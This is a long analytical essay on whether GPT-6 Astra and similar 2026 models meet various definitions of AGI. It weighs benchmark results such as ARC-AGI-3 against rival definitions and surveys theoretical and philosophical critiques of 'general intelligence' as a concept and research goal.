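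There is still reason to be wary of it, because a near-perfect score can depend heavily on the harness. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026), NVIDIA got 100% by adding elaborate memory and tools to Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model that scores about 30% without them. In its announcement, OpenAI also compares Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and notes in a footnote that Astra ran in OpenAI's own harness. The fairer comparison is probably between 7.8% and 62.7%, which is still an enormous jump for two months.

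Astra's action counts were more surprising. With the adapter and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation found that the best models play about as efficiently as people once they have learned how a game works. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games, because it thought machines would need to explore more. The baseline is fairly demanding, because it leaves out people who got stuck. TechRepublic reports that the average human tester scored 48%.

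Astra's notes partly show how it did this. It invented a compact notation for each game. For example, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" recorded the order in which to move two coloured mechanisms. But according to Huxiu, it discards each notation after use, so it does not build up a method from one game to the next.

Efficiency can also be measured in money. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or at least $171 a game, since the foundation has 110 private games in all. The foundation paid its human testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. The price of a run will presumably fall, but for now it costs less to have a person learn an unfamiliar game.

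ARC Prize warned at the test's launch that a perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI". It kept to this in September, when it called Astra a step change but added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI." The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that they measure "a very specific part of AGI", namely reasoning about new problems and adapting efficiently. ARC Prize's definition of AGI covers any skill a human can acquire, and Astra has met the efficiency requirement for one small family of skills.

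Other definitions based on learning are harder to apply. Nobody can calculate Legg and Hutter's score, and it has no pass mark. Astra fits part of Wang's description, because it can handle tasks its makers did not specify, even with limited information, but it does not seem to retain what it learns in a game. Bennett's artificial scientist would choose its own questions and run its own experiments. OpenAI reports that Astra helped to prove new results about the gaps between prime numbers, which is impressive but much less than Bennett describes.

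### Doing paid work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by "most economically valuable work", and the announcement includes several tests of such work. OSWorld 2.0 covers tasks on a computer desktop, AutomationBench covers office processes, and Agents' Last Exam covers complex professional tasks.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best rival listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | 72.6% | 65.7% | 70.2% (Claude Opus 5) |
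| Agents' Last Exam | 59.3% | 53.6% | 55.5% (Claude Opus 5) |
| AutomationBench | 41.4% | 18.1% | 31.4% (Claude Fable 5.1) |

Astra leads on all three, and on OSWorld 2.0 it takes about 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 for its predecessor. The 72.6% score includes partial credit, so it is not the share of tasks Astra completed. For example, an expenses claim that is three-quarters finished may earn three-quarters of a point, even though the employee would not be reimbursed. The score also comes from a subset of tasks that need no internet connection.

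A larger problem is that the charter requires AI to outperform humans, and OpenAI's tables compare Astra only with other models. A score of 41.4% could be poor or excellent, depending on how an experienced office worker would do on the same tasks. OpenAI's own test of economically valuable work, GDPval, seems the obvious one to cite, but TechRepublic noticed that the launch materials left it out. The omission is odd for a company whose president was talking about AGI that day, though it doesn't show that Astra did badly.

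Reliability matters at least as much as the average score. Huxiu reports that Astra can work independently for about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only about 70 minutes at 80%. Most employers would dismiss someone who failed at one job in five, so even the shorter figure overstates how long Astra can safely go unsupervised. These limits are relevant to the charter's definition, which also includes the words "highly autonomous".

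People who use the model for real work are more enthusiastic. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school who had early access, said that it did complex and meaningful work for him and could work on one job for days. His playful example was a walk-through reconstruction of the Library of Alexandria, with readable scrolls and several rival accounts of how the library was lost. Astra had to combine programming, historical research, design and storytelling to build it. Earlier models could do each of these but struggled to turn them into one finished product. Huxiu, which reported Mollick's account, adds that nearly all such praise came from people with early access or a business relationship with OpenAI.

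All of this concerns work at a computer. The announcement doesn't cover nursing, building or driving, which are economically valuable too. Whether that omission matters depends on what "most" applies to in the charter's definition, which is unresolved. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asks why economic value should set the threshold for general intelligence at all. She told Information Age that the charter's definition favours productivity over things like care and ethical judgement. Even if one accepts that definition, OpenAI has not shown that Astra meets it.

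Test scores in OpenAI's announcement also weaken the claim that this particular model crossed a line. The announcement includes an overall index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, on which Astra scores 61.2 and three Claude models score higher, the best at 65.7. If general ability on tests were enough, Anthropic could have made the same claim for Claude Fable 5.1, which came out earlier that week.

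### Matching a person

Definitions that compare AI with the human mind require testing every important ability and giving people the same tests. OpenAI's score tables cover mathematics, science, medicine, programming, computer use, long documents, abstract puzzles and, in one test, reading sheet music for string quartets. They do not cover hearing, attention, social understanding, or remembering what somebody said the day before. The AGI Society likewise found that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed components of general intelligence.

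Memory is the most important of these gaps, because GPT-5 scored zero for long-term storage on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale. On a test of finding eight items hidden in a document, Astra scored 100% for documents of up to about 512,000 tokens (chunks of text, often a word or part of one) and 96.3% for documents up to twice as long. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, it can also keep notes and search its earlier work. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call this another "capability contortion". Brockman thinks writing things down works so well that it may not matter. He told Stratechery that a scratchpad with a fairly short context goes "unreasonably far". Teaching Astra something over several weeks, then comparing it with people who had learned the same thing, would help settle this.

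Another neglected ability is knowing when to ask for help, which Morris and colleagues list among the things a general system should be able to do. In one demonstration, OpenAI asked Astra and an older model to build a job-hunting website for somebody changing careers. The older model worked for 13 minutes and 15 seconds and delivered a finished site, while Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person wanted to move into. This is a good sign, but it is a single example that OpenAI chose.

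Walsh was confident that people would find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". He is probably right, but the importance of such failures depends on the definition of AGI. They would keep Astra from scoring 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale. *Levels of AGI* requires a system to reach its standard on most tasks, not all of them, so a few such failures would not disqualify Astra.

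Astra clearly counts as Emerging AGI on that scale, as ChatGPT did in 2023. To be Competent, it would have to match the median skilled adult at most non-physical tasks. That seems plausible, given how well it does at programming and at mathematics, a weak point in 2023. The consultancy Forrester apparently agrees, judging by the title of its *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. But showing this convincingly would require comparing Astra with skilled adults across a broad range of tasks, and OpenAI's announcement does not include such a comparison.

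### Coffee, quartets of equations and a bet

A week after the launch, on 10 September, the AGI Society published its own comparison of Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed. It began by conceding that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI". The earliest test listed is Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Another is the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something that its designers cannot explain from its design. For both of these, the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. Other tests require a body, which Astra lacks. In the one named after Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen.

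The society also pointed out that an ability OpenAI has demonstrated with several systems is not necessarily an ability of the one it released. In the same few days, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. A stronger internal model had found the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it.

One recent test on the list is a bet that Gary Marcus made at the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and was much more optimistic about AI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the bet's ten tasks, and a panel of judges will decide the result. If AI systems can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those odds, Brundage needs to be about 91% sure of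 winning for the bet to make financial sense.

Marcus returned to these tasks in September. He replied to Huang within hours, complaining of "no evidence and no definitions" and of an attempt to settle a scientific question "by corporate fiat". *On Progress Toward AGI*, a forum discussion, quotes him as also writing that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks.

Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. He also accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts by helping to write Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which requires only the abilities of a well-educated adult, and then changing the subject to his bet. The objection is fair. One task is to write a book good enough for a Pulitzer prize, which very few well-educated adults could do, and Marcus and Brundage acknowledge that the criteria cover both AGI and "intelligence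 on par with leading humans". The accusation is unfair, because the bet came before the definition. Marcus had already endorsed both standards when he cited the harder one in September.

The bet also differs from most definitions in that it counts what "AI systems" can do, so eight separate programs, each good at one task, might win it for Brundage without any of them being general.

### Did AGI arrive in 2023?

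Some researchers had already argued that a model before Astra was a form of AGI, which conflicts with calling Astra the first. In March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which described their experiments with an early version of GPT-4. They could not be sure which standard test questions the model had seen in training, so they invented unusual ones, such as writing code to draw a unicorn or proving in rhyme that there are infinitely many prime numbers. GPT-4 did surprisingly well on these but badly on tasks that required planning ahead, so they called it an early and incomplete AGI. They admitted that their method was informal, and a set of striking examples tends to leave out unremarkable failures.

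Agüera y Arcas and Norvig went further later that year, arguing that the language models of the time were already general because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning a system that masters it gains much broader abilities. In people, other abilities can survive without language, and someone who loses the ability to speak after a brain injury may still be able to do arithmetic, play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models don't separate language from reasoning so cleanly, and that they can now use other programs for tasks they do poorly.

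Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, does not accept that such systems are general. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet or use so much computing power for a simple query. It would be more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would still learn and reason better. This is close to Chollet's complaint about skill gained through massive training, and it also applies to Astra, which OpenAI trained on more than 100,000 processors. But Bach sets a standard above human efficiency, and he objects mainly to how a system gets its abilities. Someone who defines generality as the range of tasks a system can handle could agree with him on these points and still call GPT-4 general.

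Goertzel has used Astra and says it only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. This too is reasonable to want from AGI, but plenty of generally intelligent people have never done anything Goertzel couldn't do. Marcus's ten tasks are even more demanding. All three objections concern efficiency or quality, while Agüera y Arcas's argument concerns breadth, and on breadth alone it is hard to answer. But it doesn't support Huang's announcement, because by that definition AGI had already existed for more than three years when he made it.

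### The newer models

Other models soon joined Astra at the top. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% on ARC-AGI-3 in October, followed in November by Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%. Three companies now have models that perform at a level only OpenAI had reached in early September, so any conclusion about AGI drawn from Astra's score applies to this whole generation of models.

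None of this changes a verdict. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* gives one score per model but mixes scores from both harnesses. The GPT-6 family's score, 99.95%, matches the Provider Adapter and not the standard harness. A high score for a newer model therefore does not by itself show that it can manage with only its own notes. The leaders also all score above 97%, so the test is of little further use for telling which of them learns best. The foundation is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself. Better scores at grid games would not help judge a model by the charter or the human yardsticks, because that requires a comparison with people at work and across the full range of mental abilities, which is still missing.

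| Definition | Evidence on GPT-6 Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Broad ability, even if weak (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Handles requests on almost any subject, as the models of 2023 did | Yes, but so were earlier models |
| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | Nobody can calculate the score | None, since there is no pass mark |
| Learning any human skill as efficiently as a human | 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, with fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels | Met for small games, not shown for other skills |
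| Adaptation with too little knowledge and resources (Wang) | Works out new games as it plays, but keeps little afterwards | Arguable |
| An artificial scientist (Bennett) | Helped to prove results about prime numbers | Not shown |
| Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | 72.6%, 59.3% and 41.4% on tests of computer work, with no human scores beside them | Not shown |
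| Creating a billion-dollar company (Huang in March) | No example | Not met |
| *Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues) | Wide range of tasks, but no broad comparison with skilled adults | Emerging, and plausibly Competent |
| Ten human abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Strong at mathematics and reasoning, with no results for hearing or lasting memory | Not shown |
| Eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 | Marcus knew of none that any AI had done by the launch | Not met at launch |

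## Is "general intelligence" a coherent idea?

One model can meet some definitions of AGI and fail others. Some researchers think no definition can solve this problem, because the idea of general intelligence is itself confused. Their best-known argument is mathematical.

### No free lunch

The argument rests on the no-free-lunch theorem, which Chollet also cited against measuring intelligence over all possible environments. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved that all search methods do equally well on average across every possible problem, if each problem counts equally. A similar theorem covers learning from examples.

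Suppose that a lamp is either on (1) or off (0) each day. A learner sees the lamp on two days and has to predict the third. There are eight possible three-day records:

| Record | Predict no change | Predict a change | Always predict "on" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 001 | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 010 | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 011 | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 100 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
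| 101 | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 110 | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 111 | Right | Wrong | Right |

Each method is right in four of the eight cases. No method could do better, because whatever happens on the first two days, there is one record in which the lamp is on the next day and one in which it is off.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) uses the theorem to reject any definition of AGI that covers every computable task. It argues that a useful definition has to describe something feasible. It adds that a system has limited energy for learning, so dividing that energy among infinitely many tasks leaves almost nothing for each.

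The usual reply is that the real world is not a random draw from all possible problems. Counting the eight records equally amounts to assuming that somebody sets the lamp each day by tossing a fair coin, in which case there is nothing to learn. If the lamp stays as it was nine days out of ten, predicting no change is right 90% of the time and predicting a change only 10%. Such regular behaviour is rare among the mathematical possibilities. The lamp changes at most once in only 40 of the 1,048,576 possible 20-day records. The theorem therefore averages almost entirely over noise. A method that works wherever objects persist and causes have regular effects must do worse on problems without those regularities, but people don't face such problems in the real world.

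The theorem also does not apply to Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, which gives simple environments much more weight than complicated ones. Goldfeder and colleagues call that definition unfeasible too, because no finite system could do well in every computable environment. But the formula sets no minimum score, so a system that does well in only some environments gets a lower score.

The argument about energy assumes that tasks have nothing in common, but learning to read helps with law, cookery and chess. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share a structure, though it can hurt when they compete for the same capacity. They expect an AI that folds both proteins and laundry to be worse at proteins than a specialist, unless it "internally recovers specialization", for example by sending each task to a different part of itself. This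 exception is a large concession, because a single system made of well-coordinated specialists would satisfy most people who want AGI.

A machine that can solve any problem is impossible if "any problem" includes every problem in mathematics, though hardly anyone has proposed such a machine. Majumdar points out that it would have to decide whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop, which no program can do in all cases.

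### Are people general?

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist and one of Goldfeder's co-authors, makes a less technical argument. At Meta, he called the goal "advanced machine intelligence" (AMI) instead of AGI because he considered human intelligence "actually quite specialized", as quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*.

In December 2025 this led to a public quarrel between LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun said on a podcast that people think of themselves as general, but that this is "simply an illusion". He gave the example of chess, which he said people play badly because they cannot hold enough possible moves in memory. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that even Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best human player ever, is not objectively good at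 chess, since it is fairly easy to write a program that beats him.

Hassabis replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. He used "general" to mean that a system's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He compared both brains and large AI models to Turing machines, idealised computers that can run any program.

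This theoretical point is weaker than it sounds. If learning means working out a pattern from observations, no program can learn every computable pattern. For any program that predicts whether a lamp will be on tomorrow, a second program could run the first and set the lamp to the opposite of what it predicts. The lamp would follow a definite rule, yet the first program would be wrong every day. If learning can also mean following instructions, a person with unlimited time and paper could carry out any program. But so could a cheap laptop with unlimited memory, and that does not make the laptop intelligent.

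Goldfeder and colleagues respond that people have limited time, memory and attention, so in practice they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. That is true, but that fraction is a poor measure because, as the lamp example shows, most possible problems have no pattern to find.

Hassabis's other argument is much better. People invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. This is hard to reconcile with Goldfeder and colleagues' claim that people adapt well only to the kinds of task they evolved for. Carlsen's defeats by computers show that human performance at chess has a low ceiling, not that the range of things people can learn is narrow. Goldfeder and colleagues' example of echolocation is more relevant. Some blind people learn to find their way by clicking their tongues, but no amount of practice would make them as good as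 a bat. Human adaptability does have limits, although people have partly made up for this one by building sonar.

The quarrel was partly about a word. Fortune (2026) reported that at Davos the following month, LeCun and Hassabis both said that the language models of the time were not a path to human-level intelligence. But they disagreed about timing. LeCun had called people who expected AGI within a year or two "completely delusional", while Hassabis's colleague Shane Legg thought that a minimal form could arrive by 2028. Still, the forecast LeCun rejected had to mean something to be delusional, and he evidently understood it. He said himself that people use "general intelligence" to mean human-level intelligence, so his complaint is mostly that the name is wrong.

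Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* quotes the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who goes further and says there is no general intelligence, "artificial or natural". Different problems need different abilities, and some abilities interfere with others. Young children learn quickly and flexibly, but they are poor at long-term planning because their minds are changing so fast. She expects similar trade-offs in machines.

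Her example shows that one mind cannot be best at everything at once, but not that every mind is equally narrow. A child grows into an adult who plans well, and a developer could run a flexible learner and a steady planner side by side and let them share results. It is debatable whether that combination counts as one intelligence or two, but it would have a wider range than either part.

### A different name for the goal

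Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence" (SAI). An SAI could learn to outdo people at anything they can do, and also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills. They say their definition is closest to Chollet's, except that they reject the label "general" and see no reason to tie the tests to human performance.

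This changes the label more than the requirement. "Anything people can do" is at least as broad as most definitions of AGI, and exceeding people at all of it is harder than matching them. Goldfeder and colleagues reject several rival definitions as inconsistent, on the grounds that a definition limited to human or economically valuable tasks isn't truly general. But "general" rarely means "universal" in ordinary English. A general hospital, for example, does not treat every disease. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the charge of quibbling over words, and answer that the name of a field's goal matters because believing that people are general could lead researchers to aim only at copying people. That is a reasonable worry about research strategy, but it doesn't make the other definitions contradictory.

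SAI also has some of the problems that its inventors find in other definitions. They dismiss the definition in OpenAI's charter as impossible to assess because testers would need an ever-growing set of tasks. Their own definition covers useful tasks outside the human range, but they don't define "useful" and say that others can. Speed of learning is easier to measure than they suggest if there is only one task, but harder if there are many. If one system learns languages in a day and juggling in a year, and another takes a month to learn each, someone has to decide how much juggling matters before saying which is more adaptable.

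### General relative to what?

Majumdar builds a formal argument from this difficulty. In his account, a system can be an AGI only relative to a set of tasks, a distribution (how often each task comes up), a way of scoring performance, and a budget of time, memory and other resources. He then sets nine conditions. The system must succeed at a high enough share of the tasks, adapt quickly to each, benefit from earlier experience, combine its skills and cope with small changes. It must also pursue goals, benefit from using tools, accurately judge its chances of success and respect constraints.

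His central theorem is that the same system can be an AGI under one distribution and not under another. To prove it, he takes one task that the system does well and one that it does badly, and considers two worlds, each containing only one of those tasks. It is odd to call a system general in a world with a single task, and he does not check all nine conditions, such as whether earlier experience helps. The conclusion is surely still right, but many good concepts depend on the distribution in the same way. A doctor may be competent with one clinic's patients and hopeless with another's, but "competent doctor" still means something because people have a rough idea of which patients doctors see.

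Majumdar's second main result is weaker than he suggests, and so less damaging. He writes that "arbitrarily small" changes in the distribution of tasks can stop a system from being an AGI, but his own theorem requires a shift larger than the tolerated failure rate. Suppose that the definition tolerates failure on 10% of tasks and that a system fails on 2%. The system stops qualifying only if the mix shifts by more than eight percentage points towards tasks it fails. An arbitrarily small change is enough only for a system that was already on the borderline, and small changes can also reclassify borderline cases of most other things.

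A related theorem about robustness has a similar gap. Majumdar concludes that if a change to the tasks, such as rewording the questions, lowers a system's performance on at least some of them, the system no longer meets its guarantee of robustness. The last step of the proof works only if the guarantee allows no exceptions. If it allows exceptions in 5% of cases and the rewording lowers performance in 1%, the guarantee still holds.

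He also gives a limit on how far a system's average score on n practice tasks can differ, in expectation, from its average on new tasks from the same distribution:

expected gap ≤ √(2I ÷ n)

Here I is how much information the trained system retains about the tasks it practised on. If I is small, the gap is small, so the practice score is a good guide to the new score. This is a standard result in learning theory, and it makes sense because a system that has not memorised its exercises cannot owe its practice score to memory. Majumdar concludes nearly the opposite, that when I is small, good practice results cannot reliably show broad transfer. The formula also does not set a limit on transfer to a different family of tasks, although he presents it that way in his abstract.

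His most dramatic claim is that no computer program can reliably certify AGI, so an AI cannot certify itself or its successors. He bases this on Rice's theorem, the result that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. The difficulty comes from programs that may run forever, but Majumdar's systems have a time budget. If the list of tasks is finite and each has a time limit, a tester could in principle run the system on all of them and count the successes, though this might take absurdly long. Even for programs without a time limit, the theorem rules out only a method that works for all of them, and mathematicians often prove things about particular programs. He infers that self-improvement schemes are "ill-posed" if they depend on an AI certifying its own generality. That may be so, but an AI could also improve itself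 by keeping whichever new version does better on a set of tests, without certifying that it is an AGI.

Still, a sensible rule for anyone who talks about AGI is to specify the tasks, how much each counts, what success means and what resources the system may use. Majumdar thinks that forecasts of AGI are category errors because they leave these things out. Some do, but the bet between Marcus and Brundage lists its ten tasks, the number required and a deadline, so it can be settled without a theory of generality.

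### Do AI test scores have a common factor?

Krakauer looked for an equivalent of the g factor in AI models. He collected scores for 39 language models, released between February 2019 and December 2025, on 14 benchmarks. Developers rarely report results for every benchmark, so he had only 42% of the possible scores.

Eight of the benchmarks had enough overlap for him to compare them in pairs. All 28 correlations were positive, with an average of 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. He then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models. This required complete data, which left 19 models and five benchmarks: general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. A single factor accounted for 90% of the variation, compared with 40% to 60% in people. When he shuffled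 the scores at random 10,000 times, the leading factor accounted for more than about 41% of the variation in only 5% of the shuffles.

Much of that 90% could reflect progress. Newer models are better at everything, so any two tests will appear related if the sample includes both old and new models. Krakauer therefore fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. The common factor still accounted for 77%. An earlier study by Ilić and Gignac, which he cites, found about 66% in a much larger sample of 591 models.

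The "fall" in his title is less certain. The factor accounted for 92% of the variation among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven from the following six months. Krakauer thinks that developers had begun to specialise, for instance by training models to reason at length or to use tools. On a smaller set of four tests, the figure dropped to 64% after September 2024, but only four models had complete data, too few for a significance test. He found no second factor that stood out from chance in any of the groups he could test. The decline could also be a result of rising scores, since the average rose from 59% to 80% between the two groups of seven. As models approach full marks, the differences between them shrink and random errors matter more, which weakens the correlations even if developers are not specialising.

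Krakauer also subtracted the common factor and examined the correlations that remained. Seven of the ten were negative, which he interprets as hidden trade-offs, with models gaining one skill at the expense of another. That would support Gopnik, but the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. The five tests have almost equal weights in the common factor, so each model's leftover scores must add up to roughly zero, and a model above its own general level on one test must be below it on another. If the leftover scores are about equally variable across tests, this arithmetic alone gives an average correlation of −0.25, close to the −0.24 Krakauer found. The individual correlations may still be informative, since competition mathematics stayed positively related to graduate science, and school arithmetic to programming.

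These data count against the view that general ability is purely an illusion. A model that does well on one of these tests usually does well on the others, so it makes sense to speak of its overall level. But all five tests resemble written exams, so a common factor among them is not evidence about hearing, lasting memory or running a shop. The scores may also rise together simply because a developer with more money and data can improve everything at once. Krakauer himself would rather drop the emphasis on AGI and study how many separate dimensions AI ability has.

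### An argument without an end?

Ordinary disagreements take the meaning of the words for granted. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, the philosopher Gallie (1956) gives the example of two people who disagree about whether an artist painted a picture in oils or tempera. Both know what the words mean, and a chemist could settle the matter. If they disagree about whether the picture is a work of art, however, they may not agree on what "work of art" means. Gallie thought that some concepts inevitably involve "endless disputes about their proper uses" (quoted in the encyclopedia article *Essentially contested concept*).

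Democracy is a standard example. The word expresses approval of something with several parts, such as elections and equality, which people rank differently. People apply the word differently as circumstances change, and each side knows that others dispute its use of the word. Gallie also required that the rivals trace the concept back to a shared exemplar, and that their competition might improve it. Without the exemplar, they could just be talking about different things.

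Aguilera Briones argues that AGI has several of these features. "Intelligence" is a term of praise, it has many parts, and the rival camps know that they disagree. He therefore predicts that more evidence about what AI can do will not settle the argument by itself. He tested this on the claim that the systems of 2024 and 2025 were AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. The claim held only under definitions based on performance. It failed under those based on human psychology or learning, and the economic definitions required data on whether AI was replacing workers. He did all the scoring himself and acknowledges that others would have to repeat it. The debate over GPT-6 Astra has since confirmed his prediction fairly well, because people who accepted the same test results still disagreed about whether it was AGI.

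He leaves open whether AGI meets Gallie's requirement of a shared exemplar. The human mind is the obvious candidate, but LeCun denies that it is general, and Wang would accept a machine no smarter than a mouse. Much of the dispute looks more like ordinary ambiguity, which more precise wording can clear up. If one person says that Astra learns small games efficiently and another says that nobody has shown it outperforming people at most paid work, they can both be right. The remaining dispute is over which achievement should be called AGI. It may well be endless, but engineers can measure either achievement without settling it.

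Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, is more forgiving of the term's vagueness. He compares AGI to the San Francisco Bay Area as the destination of a drive, which is clear from afar but vague close up. A driver leaving Chicago doesn't need to know exactly which towns belong to the Bay Area until near the end, because the route is the same for most of the way. The analogy fits the term's history rather well. Goertzel, Legg and Voss could use the same term in the early 2000s without agreeing on a definition, because every version of AGI was far beyond the chess programs of the time.

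The comparison assumes that the definitions lie close together, and some probably do. Language models met Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's standard by 2023, and if AI meets the one in OpenAI's charter by 2030, the gap will be short compared with the 75 years since the Dartmouth proposal. But the small robot that Wang would accept and a system that takes over most office work may require different research, so a researcher who pursues one could fail to achieve the other.

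## Should AGI be the goal of AI research?

If different definitions of AGI call for different research, a field that adopts AGI as its north-star goal, the single aim that guides the whole field, still has to decide what to work on. Some critics think the goal makes that decision harder. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul et al., 2025), written by a group that includes employees of Google and the AI company Hugging Face, describes six "traps" that lead researchers to choose their goals badly. The paper accepts that the traps exist elsewhere in AI research, but argues that talk of AGI makes each of them worse.

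### Six traps

The "illusion of consensus" arises when people use the same word to mean different things. The announcements of September 2026 are a later example, since Huang and Brockman both thought AGI had arrived and neither defined it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues do not object to disagreement itself. Fairness researchers, for example, know that the mathematical definitions of fairness conflict, so they can argue openly about which to use.

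"Supercharging bad science" happens when a vague concept makes a modest result look important. In 2022, one team found that its model could link particular objects to a more general visual context and presented this as evidence of "imagination". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also complain that researchers search their data for something interesting, then write it up as though they had set out to test it. A hypothesis about AGI makes this easier because almost any good score seems to support it.

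People who "presume value-neutrality" treat a choice about values as purely technical. The paper's example is Legg and Hutter's formula for universal intelligence. Someone has to decide which environments count most in the formula, but that decision has little social effect unless people use the formula to choose what to build.

In a "goal lottery", luck or incentives determine which goals researchers adopt. The name comes from the "hardware lottery", the idea that neural networks made their comeback partly because suitable chips happened to be available. One such incentive is that a top benchmark score brings money and reputation, even if it is a poor measure of how useful the model is. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also cite the decades in which researchers neglected neural networks while industry bet on expert systems, which follow hand-written rules. But expert systems were narrow products,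 so luck or incentives can evidently lead the field to poor goals even when it isn't aiming at AGI.

Developers incur "generality debt" when they rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for and how to test it. The term comes from technical debt, the extra work that programmers create for later by taking shortcuts now. An engineer can test a lift with the loads it will normally carry, but nobody can list the normal operating conditions of a machine that is supposed to act in any environment. This complaint depends on the pursuit of generality, whereas the others would mostly still apply if everyone stopped saying "AGI".

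"Normalized exclusion" means leaving out experts from other fields and the people a technology affects. The paper's best-known example is image software that labelled Black people as gorillas. Companies still hadn't fully fixed the problem eight years after its discovery. The failure was serious, but the software was a narrow classifier, not an attempt to build AGI. A better example is the $100 billion profit threshold for AGI, which two companies agreed on although the technology was supposed to benefit everyone.

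The paper shows that all six problems exist. It doesn't compare research on AGI with other AI research, so the claim that AGI makes these problems worse is supported by arguments and examples.

### Many goals instead of one

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state their goals much more specifically, pursue many goals by many methods, and let more people help choose those goals, including users and the workers who label data. The field could, for example, divide computing power more evenly instead of putting most of it into AGI. TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* quotes a related complaint from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, about "the vast investments in scaling".

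Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think better definitions of AGI will not be enough to contain the hype, because the words "intelligence" and "generality" raise such high expectations. They admit that they cannot rule out the possibility, and they credit *Levels of AGI* with bringing disagreements into the open. Events have supported their view. *Levels of AGI* provided a scale in 2023, but Huang announced AGI almost three years later without mentioning any level.

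They also argue that people like AGI as a goal because it unifies the field, and that this unity conflicts with having many goals and methods. The conflict over methods is less serious than it sounds. Goertzel wanted his AGI conferences to be open to every method, and *Position* (2026), which keeps AGI as the goal, argues that just enlarging a single model brings diminishing returns and that researchers should pay more attention to systems of AI agents.

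Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest that if the field must have one overall goal, it should be "supporting and benefiting human beings". That goal is at least as vague as AGI, and OpenAI's charter already promises to benefit all of humanity. They reply that there are established ways to find out whether a technology meets the needs of its users or patients. Those methods apply to a particular product with a particular purpose, so specific goals would guide research more than the overall one.

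### Values inside the definitions

A year earlier, three of the same authors argued in *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) that no definition of AGI can be neutral, because "intelligence" is what philosophers call a thick concept. A thick concept both describes something and evaluates it. Calling a body "healthy", for example, describes its condition and also expresses approval of it.

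Some definitions of AGI make their underlying values explicit. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed testing whether an AI could turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed measuring the fraction of human jobs that a machine could do acceptably. Neither test counts unpaid work such as caring for one's parents.

Other choices are harder to notice. A definition that leaves out physical tasks implies that they matter less and may draw money away from robotics. Most tests also involve one system working alone, although people solve many problems in groups. Bostrom, by contrast, compared machines with humanity's combined intellect as well as with individuals.

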